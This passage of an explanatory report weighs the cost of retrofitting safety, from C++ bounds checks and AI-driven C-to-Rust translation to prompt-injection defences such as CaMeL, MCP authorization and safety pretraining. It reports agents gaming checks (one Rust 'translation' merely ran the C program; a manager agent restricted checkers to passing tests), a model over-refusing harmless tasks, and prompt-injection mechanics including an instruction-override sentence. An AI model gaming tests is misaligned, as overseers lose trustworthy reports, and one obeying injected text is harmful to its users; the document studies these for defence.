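The ordinary library could look up the length, but it does not check the index in `marks[3]` against it. The hardened library makes this check before accessing the element, and nobody has to edit the line.

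Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company turned these checks on, first in Chrome in 2022 and later on the servers behind Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps. The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%, so a company would need about one extra machine for every 330 it runs, which is still a lot of machines at Google's size. The overhead is low partly because the compiler removes redundant checks, such as one inside a loop that already stops at the vector's length. A few speed-critical sections keep unchecked accesses, and engineers review those by hand.

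The rollout took more than a year. Engineers first ran the checks in tests, where they exposed hundreds of bugs, and then extended them to live services over several months. Google does not say how many hours this took. The checks have uncovered over 1,000 bugs in all, some more than ten years old, and fixing them reduced crashes from invalid memory accesses by 30%. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year.

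Annex K produced new bugs partly because C's designers had chosen not to store each buffer's size, so programmers had to supply it themselves. A C++ vector has stored its own length since the first C++ standard in 1998. The easy retrofit of the 2020s, in which Google began checking that length by default, depended on this decision made over twenty years earlier.

This kind of hardening stops working once a program takes a bare address from a vector, as in the third line of the example, because the library can no longer check how the program uses that address. Google is converting such code to what it calls Safe Buffers, which require a check on every access, but the conversion requires editing the code. Bounds checks also don't catch stale pointers. Out-of-bounds accesses accounted for 40% of the memory-error exploits that Google's researchers tracked in real attacks over about a decade,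 so even perfect bounds checking would have left most of those exploits possible.

Other C++ users can now get the same protection more easily. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google worked with Apple on the hardened library. Herb Sutter, a veteran of the C++ standards committee, says the new C++26 standard includes a version that covers dozens of the most common operations.

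### Tagging memory in hardware

Memory tagging can catch stale pointers as well as overflows. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the version in the iPhone 17. When a program requests a block of memory, the system gives the block a small secret number, called a tag, and puts a copy in the pointer. At each access, the processor compares the two and stops the access if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails. When the system reuses a released block, it changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer works.

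This resembles the model language of Azevedo de Amorim and his co-authors, in which every block had a unique identifier. Real hardware needs shorter tags to save memory. Arm, whose processor designs Apple builds on, uses four-bit tags, which allow only 16 values, so a stale pointer's tag will sometimes match by chance. Even these small tags take up about 3% of the memory they protect, because there is one for every 16 bytes.

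Arm published the first version of its memory tagging technology in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple considered it too weak to stop attackers. In one mode it reported errors late, which gave an attacker time to act, and it did not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables. Arm published an improved version in 2022, after working with Apple on these problems. Apple spent five years on the whole project and gave up chip area, processor speed and memory for it, though Apple does not say how much of each. To limit the slowdown, Apple tags only small blocks of memory and relies on software to keep larger ones apart.

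Programmers don't have to rewrite their code to benefit from the protection, but users have to buy a new device to get all of it. Older iPhones get only the software part, without the tags.

Apple's security researchers tried to rebuild known attacks against the new system and failed, even when they substituted different bugs. The remaining gaps include overflows that stay inside a single block. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an attack that worked on a Mac despite the tagging. It started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of the machine. Calif's researchers found the bugs on 25 April and had a working attack by 1 May, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

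Calif guesses that Apple spent billions of dollars on the system, and points out that Apple meant it to make attacks more expensive, not impossible. Most of the added expense for attackers was the time of rare experts, so an AI model that saves those experts weeks of work removes some of the protection Apple paid for.

### Leaving old code alone

Android's engineers took a cheaper approach to most of their old code and left it where it was. Google justifies this with an observation about how long flaws survive. People find and fix them over time, so the number left in a piece of code falls roughly exponentially:

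```
flaws left after t years = flaws at the start × e^(−t / L)
```

*L* is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google puts it at about 2.5 years for Android and Chromium, which makes five-year-old code 7.4 times less dense in flaws than new code. A 2022 study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, and by its figures five-year-old code is only 3.4 times less dense. That corresponds to an *L* of about 4.1 years. For code that starts with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives:

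| Age of the code | Flaws left if *L* is 2.5 years | Flaws left if *L* is 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 135 | 295 |
| 10 years | 18 | 87 |

Rewriting a line costs about the same whatever its age, but rewriting a ten-year-old line removes far fewer flaws than rewriting a new one. A limited budget is therefore best spent writing new code in a safe language. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch new work to a safe language. By the end, the codebase contained more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory flaws. Memory flaws in Android fell even faster than in the simulation.

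This corrects the earlier model of repair costs, which assumed that every unit of unsafe code does the same harm each year. If code does less harm as it ages, a company can avoid much of the cost by leaving older code unrepaired.

However, the formula is based only on flaws that somebody eventually found, because an undiscovered flaw has no recorded lifetime. The decade-old bugs that Google found when it hardened its C++ library suggest that more flaws may survive for a long time than the formula implies. Flaws also remain until somebody finds and fixes them and users install the fix. An old C program in a factory controller gets no safer with age if nobody maintains it. Google also acknowledges that other security work may have contributed to Android's success.

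Mixing languages adds work because old and new code must call each other. The Linux kernel uses wrappers for this, and Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve the connection between Rust and C++. But a safe component can also make other protections unnecessary. Chromium runs risky C++ code in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the damage an attacker can do. After its developers rewrote the QR code generator in Rust, they could run it outside the sandbox, and it became 20 times faster. Comparisons of checked and unchecked code usually leave out this kind of gain.

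### Rewriting by hand and by rule

Migration removes the unsafe code altogether, but doing it by hand is slow. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft has been rewriting core parts of Windows in Rust since 2020 and has given no completion date.

Automatic translators that follow fixed rules are much faster. The best known, C2Rust, converts C almost statement by statement and usually preserves the program's behaviour. But most of the Rust it produces uses raw pointers inside `unsafe` blocks, so the memory-safety problem remains.

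C2Rust's output is also hard to maintain. Tadesse and colleagues compared its translations of seven small standard Unix tools with versions that volunteers had written in Rust by hand. The translations came to about 65,000 lines and the handwritten versions to about 10,500. For `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, the translation had 5,859 lines and the handwritten version had 163. Line counts exaggerate the gap because the translations include many repeated declarations, but the translations are still harder to maintain.

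Translation can also make programs slower. In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed 19 operations, such as compressing a file, in C programs and their C2Rust translations. Twelve ran more than 3% slower in Rust, eight of them by over 25% and the worst by 62%. Some of the slowdown came from checks that Rust adds. Much of it came from the translation method rather than from safety, because the translations kept C-style code that the Rust compiler could not optimize well.

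Yuan and colleagues then gave a language model rules for fixing the patterns they had found. Of 41 operations from other projects, the model made 40 faster than the C2Rust version, and 18 ended up faster than the original C.

### Six interpreters at eight cents a line

Language models can also do the translation itself and reorganize a program to suit Rust's ownership rules. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed cost figures. Interpreters run other programs, often from strangers, so memory errors in them are especially dangerous. They are also hard to translate in pieces, because a single feature such as error handling may involve code in a dozen files.

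The researchers built a system called Reboot, in which several AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, divide up the work:

1. One agent lists the interpreter's features and plans an order for removing them.
2. Agents remove features from the C program a few at a time and test each smaller version. An interpreter for JavaScript, mujs, went through 16 such reductions, until it could do little more than print a fixed piece of text.
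3. Agents translate this smallest version into Rust.
4. They restore the features in Rust one step at a time, and each version must pass its tests before they continue.

Separate agents run the tests and review the code, and a manager agent decides the next step. If the agents get stuck, the system prompts a person to intervene. Each of the six translations took 28 to 90 hours and needed 1 to 11 interventions of about five minutes each.

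None of the resulting Rust contained an `unsafe` block, and all six programs passed every test the agents had been given. The programs did worse on tests that the researchers had written but not shown to the agents.

| Program | Lines of C | Cost of AI use | Cents per line | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | $714 | 11.3 | 79% |
| bc | 7,525 | $463 | 6.2 | 79% |
| wren | 8,325 | $950 | 11.4 | 92% |
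| picoc | 8,486 | $971 | 11.4 | 70% |
| mujs | 17,090 | $958 | 5.6 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | $1,782 | 7.7 | 62% |

Awk cost $714 for 6,332 lines, or 11.3 cents a line, and bc cost $463 for 7,525 lines, or 6.2 cents a line. The average across all six programs is 8.2 cents. The two largest programs were among the cheapest per line, so the cost per line shows no sign of rising with size, at least up to 23,000 lines.

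These prices are for a program that still contains errors, and they exclude most of the human work. One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing the unseen tests. At an assumed $100 an hour, that adds $1,000 to $2,000 per program, or 8 to 17 cents a line, so checking the translation cost at least as much as producing it. Correcting the failures would add to the cost.

To measure the safety benefit, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. The Rust version eliminated 14 of them. In four more, the program could still fail, for instance by running out of memory, but no longer corrupted its data. The last two let an attacker crash the program by making it call itself too many times, which Rust does not prevent. In five of the six translated programs, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as in the original.

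The experiment also showed why someone has to supervise the agents. When the researchers skipped the feature-by-feature method for pocketpy, the translating agent wrote a Rust program that ran the original C program. On a second attempt, the manager agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

### Bigger programs, cheaper models and C++

Other 2026 results suggest that the method matters as much as the model. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first documents the C code, then uses that documentation to guide the translation. It translated eight C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines. All eight compiled and kept 93% or 98% of the original features, depending on the model. An ordinary coding agent's translations also all compiled, but they kept only about half of the features.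 This comparison favours the new system, because the researchers scored features by comparing documentation, and the system had used the same kind of comparison to correct its own work. The gap was smaller on ordinary tests, where the new system scored 95% and the ordinary agent 80% with the weaker of the two models.

Most of this research concerns C, but much of the code companies want to replace is C++. C++ is harder to translate because more of a program's behaviour is implicit. For example, an object may close a file when it goes out of scope, without any visible instruction at that point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Req2Rust*, had agents write down all such behaviour before translating. Their translations of seven C++ projects passed 92% of the available tests, compared with 70% for an ordinary coding agent.

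The AI part of the work can be cheaper still. In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an inexpensive model for most of the work on 23 C programs, the largest of which had 13,200 lines, at an average cost of $0.48 per program. An earlier system had cost about $800 for a single program of 2,937 lines, or 27 cents a line. The new translations passed 87% of the checks in their tests, and where some checks failed, a developer needed an average of 4.5 hours to finish the translation. At $100 an hour, that is $450 of human work, so cheaper models can hardly reduce the total, but more accurate ones could.

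### What counts as a correct translation

The US Department of Defense once required Ada, and its research agency, DARPA, now funds TRACTOR, a research programme that aims to translate large amounts of old C into safe Rust. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe how the programme judges the translations in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. By September 2026 they had released two sets of small test programs and three larger projects. They score each translation for correct behaviour, safety, speed and natural Rust style, roughly in that order of importance.

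Even correct behaviour is difficult to define. If a C program writes past the end of an array but happens to print the right answer, its behaviour is undefined, so there is no official result to preserve. Okhravi and colleagues use the compiled C program's actual behaviour as the reference. They leave tests with known undefined behaviour out of the automatic score and examine them separately, so the cases that motivate the migration are the hardest to score.

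Safety is also hard to measure. A translated library needs some `unsafe` code at the boundary to work with the C programs that call it, and counting `unsafe` operations can't show whether each one was necessary. One team's translation contained a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that should have called it. Instead, the wrapper repeated the whole function in unsafe code, so the safe version never ran.

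Tadesse and colleagues found similar trade-offs in their seven Unix tools. Translators that used language models removed some unsafe code but introduced other problems, such as new ways for the program to halt. None of their translations matched the handwritten versions on every measure of quality, although the handwritten code also had faults, especially in readability. The study used older translators than Reboot, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

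### What governments have asked for

In 2024 the White House urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages. Cybersecurity Dive reported that year that more than half of critical open-source projects used unsafe ones, according to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In October the two agencies said that companies with existing products in unsafe languages should publish a plan for dealing with memory errors, known as a memory safety roadmap, by 1 January 2026. In 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency published practical advice on changing languages.

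The request was voluntary and much milder than the Ada mandate. Companies could choose the language and the pace, and were asked only to set priorities and publish them. This avoids the resentment that waivers caused, but a company can comply without repairing any code.

Official pressure probably did not cause the largest measured improvement. Android's developers began moving new code to safe languages around 2019, five years before the White House appeal, because memory flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Google had a strong reason to act on its own, since it had to keep issuing fixes for billions of users. Governments are more likely to influence companies whose customers bear most of the harm from these flaws.

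### AI finds the old flaws too

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws and write programs that exploit them on its own. Anthropic gave selected companies access before attackers could get similar tools, and began scanning thousands of open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Not all of these are memory errors, but the number suggests that old code held many more flaws than people had been finding. The case for leaving that code alone had assumed that its remaining flaws were few and hard to find.

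Such discoveries can make old code safer faster than Google's formula predicts, if somebody fixes the flaws. But finding a flaw is now much quicker than repairing it everywhere. Researchers conventionally wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. During that time, an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaw.

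### Was the retrofit more expensive?

Building bounds checks into C from the start would almost certainly have taken less work and prevented more harm than adding them later. The checks use machine time either way, but adding them later also meant searching for hidden bugs and spending years on bare pointers. Keeping array lengths in C would have spared later engineers the hardest part of this repair. The most serious consequence of the delay was decades of attacks.

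Stale pointers are different, because C's designers had no way to prevent them at compile time. Preventing them in the 1970s might have been more expensive than waiting, and waiting gave researchers time to find a better method. That argument does not apply to the enormous amount of C++ that companies wrote after the method existed.

AI has lowered the estimated cost of the remaining work. Translating and testing Google's billion lines at 17 to 25 cents each would cost $170 million to $250 million, compared with the old estimate of a trillion dollars. The new estimate is certainly too low, because it extrapolates from six C programs to a huge body of C++ and leaves out the cost of correcting errors. Even a cost a hundred times higher would be at most 2.5% of the old estimate.

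Falling repair costs can make it sensible to delay repairing existing unsafe code, but not to keep writing more. In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, the unit cost of repair falls by 40% a year and unsafe code does yearly harm worth 1% of today's repair cost. A company that stops writing unsafe code now and waits two years to repair what it has pays 0.36 times what the repair would cost today, plus 0.02 for the harm. If its unsafe code keeps growing by 50% a year, it pays 0.81 plus about 0.03, more than twice as much.

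For existing code, waiting two years to make repairs is cheaper as long as the yearly harm from leaving it unrepaired stays below about a third of today's repair cost. AI raises that harm and lowers the cost of repair. Code that reads untrusted data from the internet is likely to reach the threshold first, but its owner may not notice if customers bear the losses from attacks.

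## AI model interfaces: instructions and data in one channel

C's unchecked arrays spread for decades before the large repairs began. Language models have a similar weakness in their interface, but developers are trying to repair it while most of the products that depend on it are only a few years old.

### How a document can give orders

Consider an assistant that manages a user's email. For each request, its software assembles a prompt from pieces of text that different people wrote:

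| Piece | Who wrote it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System text | The developer | Rules for handling the user's mail |
| User text | The user | "Summarise today's messages" |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can send the user an email | A message asking the assistant to forward the user's mail |

The software joins these pieces into one sequence and divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a number. Markers separate the pieces, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the text after them differently only because it learned to from examples. The usual design doesn't stop a sentence in a stranger's message from influencing the output the same way a sentence in the developer's rules does. If the assistant can send mail, it may do so at the stranger's request.

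*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection direct when the user supplies the injected text and indirect when the text arrives in outside material such as a web page. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he knew of no reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in one kind of text while only processing another.

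### The parallel with memory corruption

Williams-King and colleagues argue that prompt injection involves the same confusion of code and data as memory corruption. An overflow like the one in `fingerd` can make a program run an outsider's data as instructions, and a language model may treat any input as a command. They conclude that defenders cannot win an arms race without a clear boundary between instructions and data, and should instead change the environment, as programmers do when they adopt a memory-safe language.

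Much of their evidence concerns how little effort attacks take. A single sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions reportedly worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. This result is a poor guide to current models. The history of C also supports a milder conclusion than theirs, because Google's hardening of old C++ prevented many errors with very little overhead, even though it did not end the arms race.

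The analogy works well for how the fault arises. When a C program passes an array to a function, the array's length isn't passed with it, and a prompt only weakly records who wrote each piece of text. In both cases the software had the information just before that step.

The comparison with memory safety works less well for the repair. The C standard defines which memory accesses are valid, so a compiler can insert a bounds check before each one. The check compares numbers, and its result doesn't depend on what the programmer meant. There is no such standard for the correct response to a paragraph of English, and no compiler can reject a wrong one. "Pay the attached bill" is data if the user asked for a summary, but it may be a legitimate instruction if the user asked the assistant to deal with the bills.

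Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a test in which the user asks an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. A rule based only on where the text came from must block both payments or allow both. They point out that four independently built defences had trouble with the same few kinds of case, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

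Training can make a language model less likely to follow instructions from an untrusted source, an advantage over memory cells, which store whatever a program writes to them.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which gives the developer's text priority over the user's, and the user's over text from outside sources. They wrote artificial examples in which these levels conflicted and used them to train GPT-3.5 to respect the ranking. Like most safety training, this was a retrofit to an existing model. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) recounts that the training made the model more robust to such conflicts.

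Developers now train a similar ranking into their main products, including GPT-5, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models still followed the lower-priority text. Researchers have since refined the training. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a training set for the most capable models. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, so a model must learn ten separate priorities, one for each pair of levels. A model can fail by missing the relevant instruction, ranking the instructions wrongly, or reasoning correctly and then giving an answer that breaks the rule.

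Training has nevertheless achieved a lot. Peters-Gill and her or his co-workers ran 949 attacks on each of five models without any outside protection.

The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large test. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in this benchmark, so some of its resistance may come with a loss of useful work.

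Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.996^1000) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts don't help against a bounds check, because it rejects every out-of-range index.

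### CaMeL: a plan that documents cannot rewrite

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates instructions from data in the software around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It builds on a design Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

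Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the report he asked for. His address is in my meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
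3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts Bob's address from the notes and returns it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, call these tags capabilities.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might allow an email only to a trusted address, and otherwise refuse or ask the user.

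In simplified form, the plan might be:

```python
notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a fourth line to the plan, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a different address. Willison's original design had no defence against that. In CaMeL, `address` carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can stop the message.

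The separation alone defeats many attacks. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack that Garby and colleagues examined, 97 required an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. The tags and policies are needed for the other 47.

Keeping track of the tags is difficult. Garby and colleagues found that a line of code can reveal a secret even when the program does not run it. For example, a variable might start as "rich" and change to "not rich" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays the same, so CaMeL does not tag it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low.

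Another weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them, each with its own CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and followed an instruction hidden in the data. They fixed this by splitting each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data with its tags still attached. The fix resembles the pointers that Ritchie proposed for C in 1990. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against this version.

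CaMeL checks its policies while the plan runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds something closer to a compile-time check. It examines every path through the plan before any tool runs, and if a path would break a rule, it sends that path back to the privileged model to correct.

### What the guarantee costs

Most of the evidence on drawbacks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and on. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on all 97 tasks with 15 open models, most of them small.

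| Test, without attacks | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (checks off) | 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% (checks off) | 37.5% |
| All tasks, 15 open models | 59.4% (no defence) | 24.9% |

In return, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed banking runs with its checks on, and all but 20 of 13,935 attacks on the open models. A separate rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026) showed the same pattern. None of the 629 attempted attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

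Some of this loss reflects weak models rather than the design. Several of the small models often failed to write a program that ran, and one failed in 68% of cases. Retries helped raise CaMeL's average use to 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. However, those tests used no security policies, and in the banking tests the policies caused a large loss even with a capable model.

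The policies hinder some useful tasks because those tasks are inherently unsafe. Paying a bill from a file, for example, means acting on text written by a stranger. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such a step, though automated tests cannot measure this well. But Willison worries that people who see too many requests will approve everything, and he doubts that ordinary users can write sensible policies.

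Other designs make different tradeoffs between security, token use and task completion. Xu, Liu and Nakayama's CapLite takes its rules from the tool descriptions and allows an action only if the user's request already states the recipient, amount or other target. No attack succeeded, and it used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens, but it completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues let the plan mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable, somewhat as `unsafe` marks an exception in Rust. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

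Bounds checks slowed Google's C++ code by 0.3%. Separating instructions from data currently makes models fail a noticeable share of tasks they could otherwise complete, so insisting on the strongest protection from the start could well have slowed progress here. The privileged model also has to write correct code from a short request, which models could not do reliably when developers settled on today's prompt format.

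### Marking data inside the model

A third approach changes the model. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Normally a word has the same initial embedding in the developer's rules as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (2025) gives the word different initial embeddings depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. The deployer labels each piece of text as one or the other, and the model rotates the data embeddings by 90 degrees. If we plot two of the numbers as a point on a graph, this rotation moves (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information, and further training teaches the model to use the difference between the two kinds of embedding.

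In a test of eight angles on the model Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation score, 71.4%, which is far from a guarantee. No processor enforces these labels the way Apple's enforces its memory tags, so ASIDE depends on what the model has learned. But it preserves the label, which an ordinary prompt blurs. Someone still has to supply the correct label, which would be hard for the bill in the earlier example.

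### The Model Context Protocol

Interfaces outside the model are also becoming fixed. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A company writes a server that provides access to a calendar, for example, and any application that follows the standard can use the server.

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication (establishing who someone is) and authorization (deciding what they may do) out of its core. Its developers said they were considering ways to add both, and until then applications and servers could use their own methods. The omission matters little when a server runs on the user's own computer, but much more when the server holds many people's data and anyone on the internet can contact it.

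The changelogs, beginning with Model Context Protocol (2025), record how the protections arrived:

| Version | Main changes to access and security |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1; labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Protection against servers that steal access tokens; a page of security advice |
| November 2025 | A standard way to find a login service; requests for extra permissions as the need arises |
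| July 2026 | Checks on which login service sent a reply; separate credentials for each service |

OAuth is an existing standard that lets a user give an application limited access, through an access token, without revealing a password. Under the Model Context Protocol's first authorization framework, a malicious server might obtain a token meant for another server. Since June 2025, an application has had to name the server it wants the token for, according to the protocol's changelog for that month. The specification still kept authorization optional.

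The July 2026 check addresses a related problem. An application may use many login services, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code that another service issued. The application must now compare the sender's name, if the reply includes one, with the name it recorded earlier. The release candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes this measure as requiring little effort and notes that the attack is more common where one application uses many servers, as MCP applications do.

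Meanwhile, the installed base grew quickly. By December 2025, MCP's software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month and about 10,000 servers were active, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a rough measure because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. If the amount of code to change did quadruple, the cost of changing each unit would have had to fall by 75% to keep the total cost constant.

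New versions also take time to spread. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

The July 2026 release broke some existing software. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that migrating would take work, especially for developers who relied on sessions, the lasting connections that this version removed. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) expected modest updates for most servers that only look things up, but a broad architectural review for those that depended on sessions or long-running work. Neither source estimates the hours or money required. Most of the disruption had little to do with safety, since the maintainers removed sessions mainly so that companies could spread requests across many machines. MCP's history is therefore weak evidence that adding authorization late took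 a lot of time or money.

The maintainers have since made changes more predictable. A feature now stays available for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The notice period spares users sudden work but also keeps old methods in use for longer, which is why one outdated way of registering applications still works.

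### The case for shipping first

The maintainers could argue that they learned what to protect by watching people use MCP. They found out from discussions with developers that authorization took up most of the time spent on connecting systems. Login services kept treating desktop programs as websites, which led to another rule in 2026. A more elaborate design in 2024 might have got such details wrong, and the March 2025 framework did need important corrections within three months. The protocol could also have failed, which would have wasted the extra work.

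*Security Mindset*, an essay by a security specialist with more than twenty years' experience, describes a similar history with cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor to a website runs as code in another visitor's browser. One organisation kept writing filters against the specialist's latest attack, and the flaw was still there every year. The industry tried many wrong answers before it understood that the reliable fix is to encode the text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. The essay also warns that security "doesn't happen by accident", because a system nobody designed to resist a particular failure will eventually fail that way.

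The argument that designers didn't yet know enough is only partly convincing for authorization. OAuth was more than ten years old in 2024, and engineers had published defences against stolen access tokens and mix-ups between login services in 2020 and 2022. MCP's designers could have required basic access control for remote servers and refined it later. They added it in under five months, whereas C's standards committee took more than twenty years after the Morris worm to remove `gets()`. A small group controlled MCP's specification and supplied the main software kits, which made this retrofit unusually easy.

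The argument is stronger for prompt injection, because nobody in 2024 had a tested way to separate instructions from data without losing the ability to do many useful tasks. Better access control does not solve that problem, because an agent authorized to use a calendar can still follow instructions that a stranger wrote in an entry. Narrower permissions do limit the damage.

Some of MCP's other additions may help more in the long run. CaMeL's privileged model needs the format of a tool's output in advance, and since June 2025 MCP servers have been able to supply output in a structured form. A policy can also use the labels that mark tools as read-only, provided the labels don't come from a dishonest server. Designers can record such information before anyone knows how best to use it.

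## AI training conventions: safety in the first stage or the last

Developers can revise a protocol such as MCP without changing the models that use it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training. Training also follows a convention. Developers leave most safety training until post-training, after the model has been trained on text that includes insults, scams and advice on committing crimes. Post-training usually includes supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, and often reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and is trained to favour the kinds that score well.

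Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) call safety training at this late stage a "post-hoc patch". They argue that it suppresses what the model learned earlier without removing it, so later training can bring it back. If they are right, safety should last longer when it starts in pretraining. Starting then might also make the model less capable, because a model trained on less text, or trained partly on ethics lessons, may learn less of everything else.

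### Labelling bad text from the start

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on very small models, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The researchers wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information or badly formatted code, depending on the task. In their most successful method, software scored every sentence or line and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers gave it the "good" marker before it generated new text. Its average score for offensive language was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

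The researchers also pretrained models in the ordinary way and introduced feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. None of these models did as well as those given feedback from the start. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 with feedback in the last half. But models given feedback from the start also received at least twice as much of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

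The markers barely lowered scores on language tests, though the models trained on code solved fewer programming problems. Deleting the bad text instead of labelling it reduced general ability more, and on two of the three tasks the loss was the largest of any method Korbak and colleagues tried.

### Harmless lessons that undo safety training

Maini and colleagues tested whether larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, stayed safe after further training. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the milder harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short moral lessons. They inserted a warning marker throughout the harmful text that remained. When the finished model writes an answer, the system keeps several drafts and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead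 to that marker.

All the models then went through the same kind of safety post-training, and all looked safe afterwards. The researchers then finetuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
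| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
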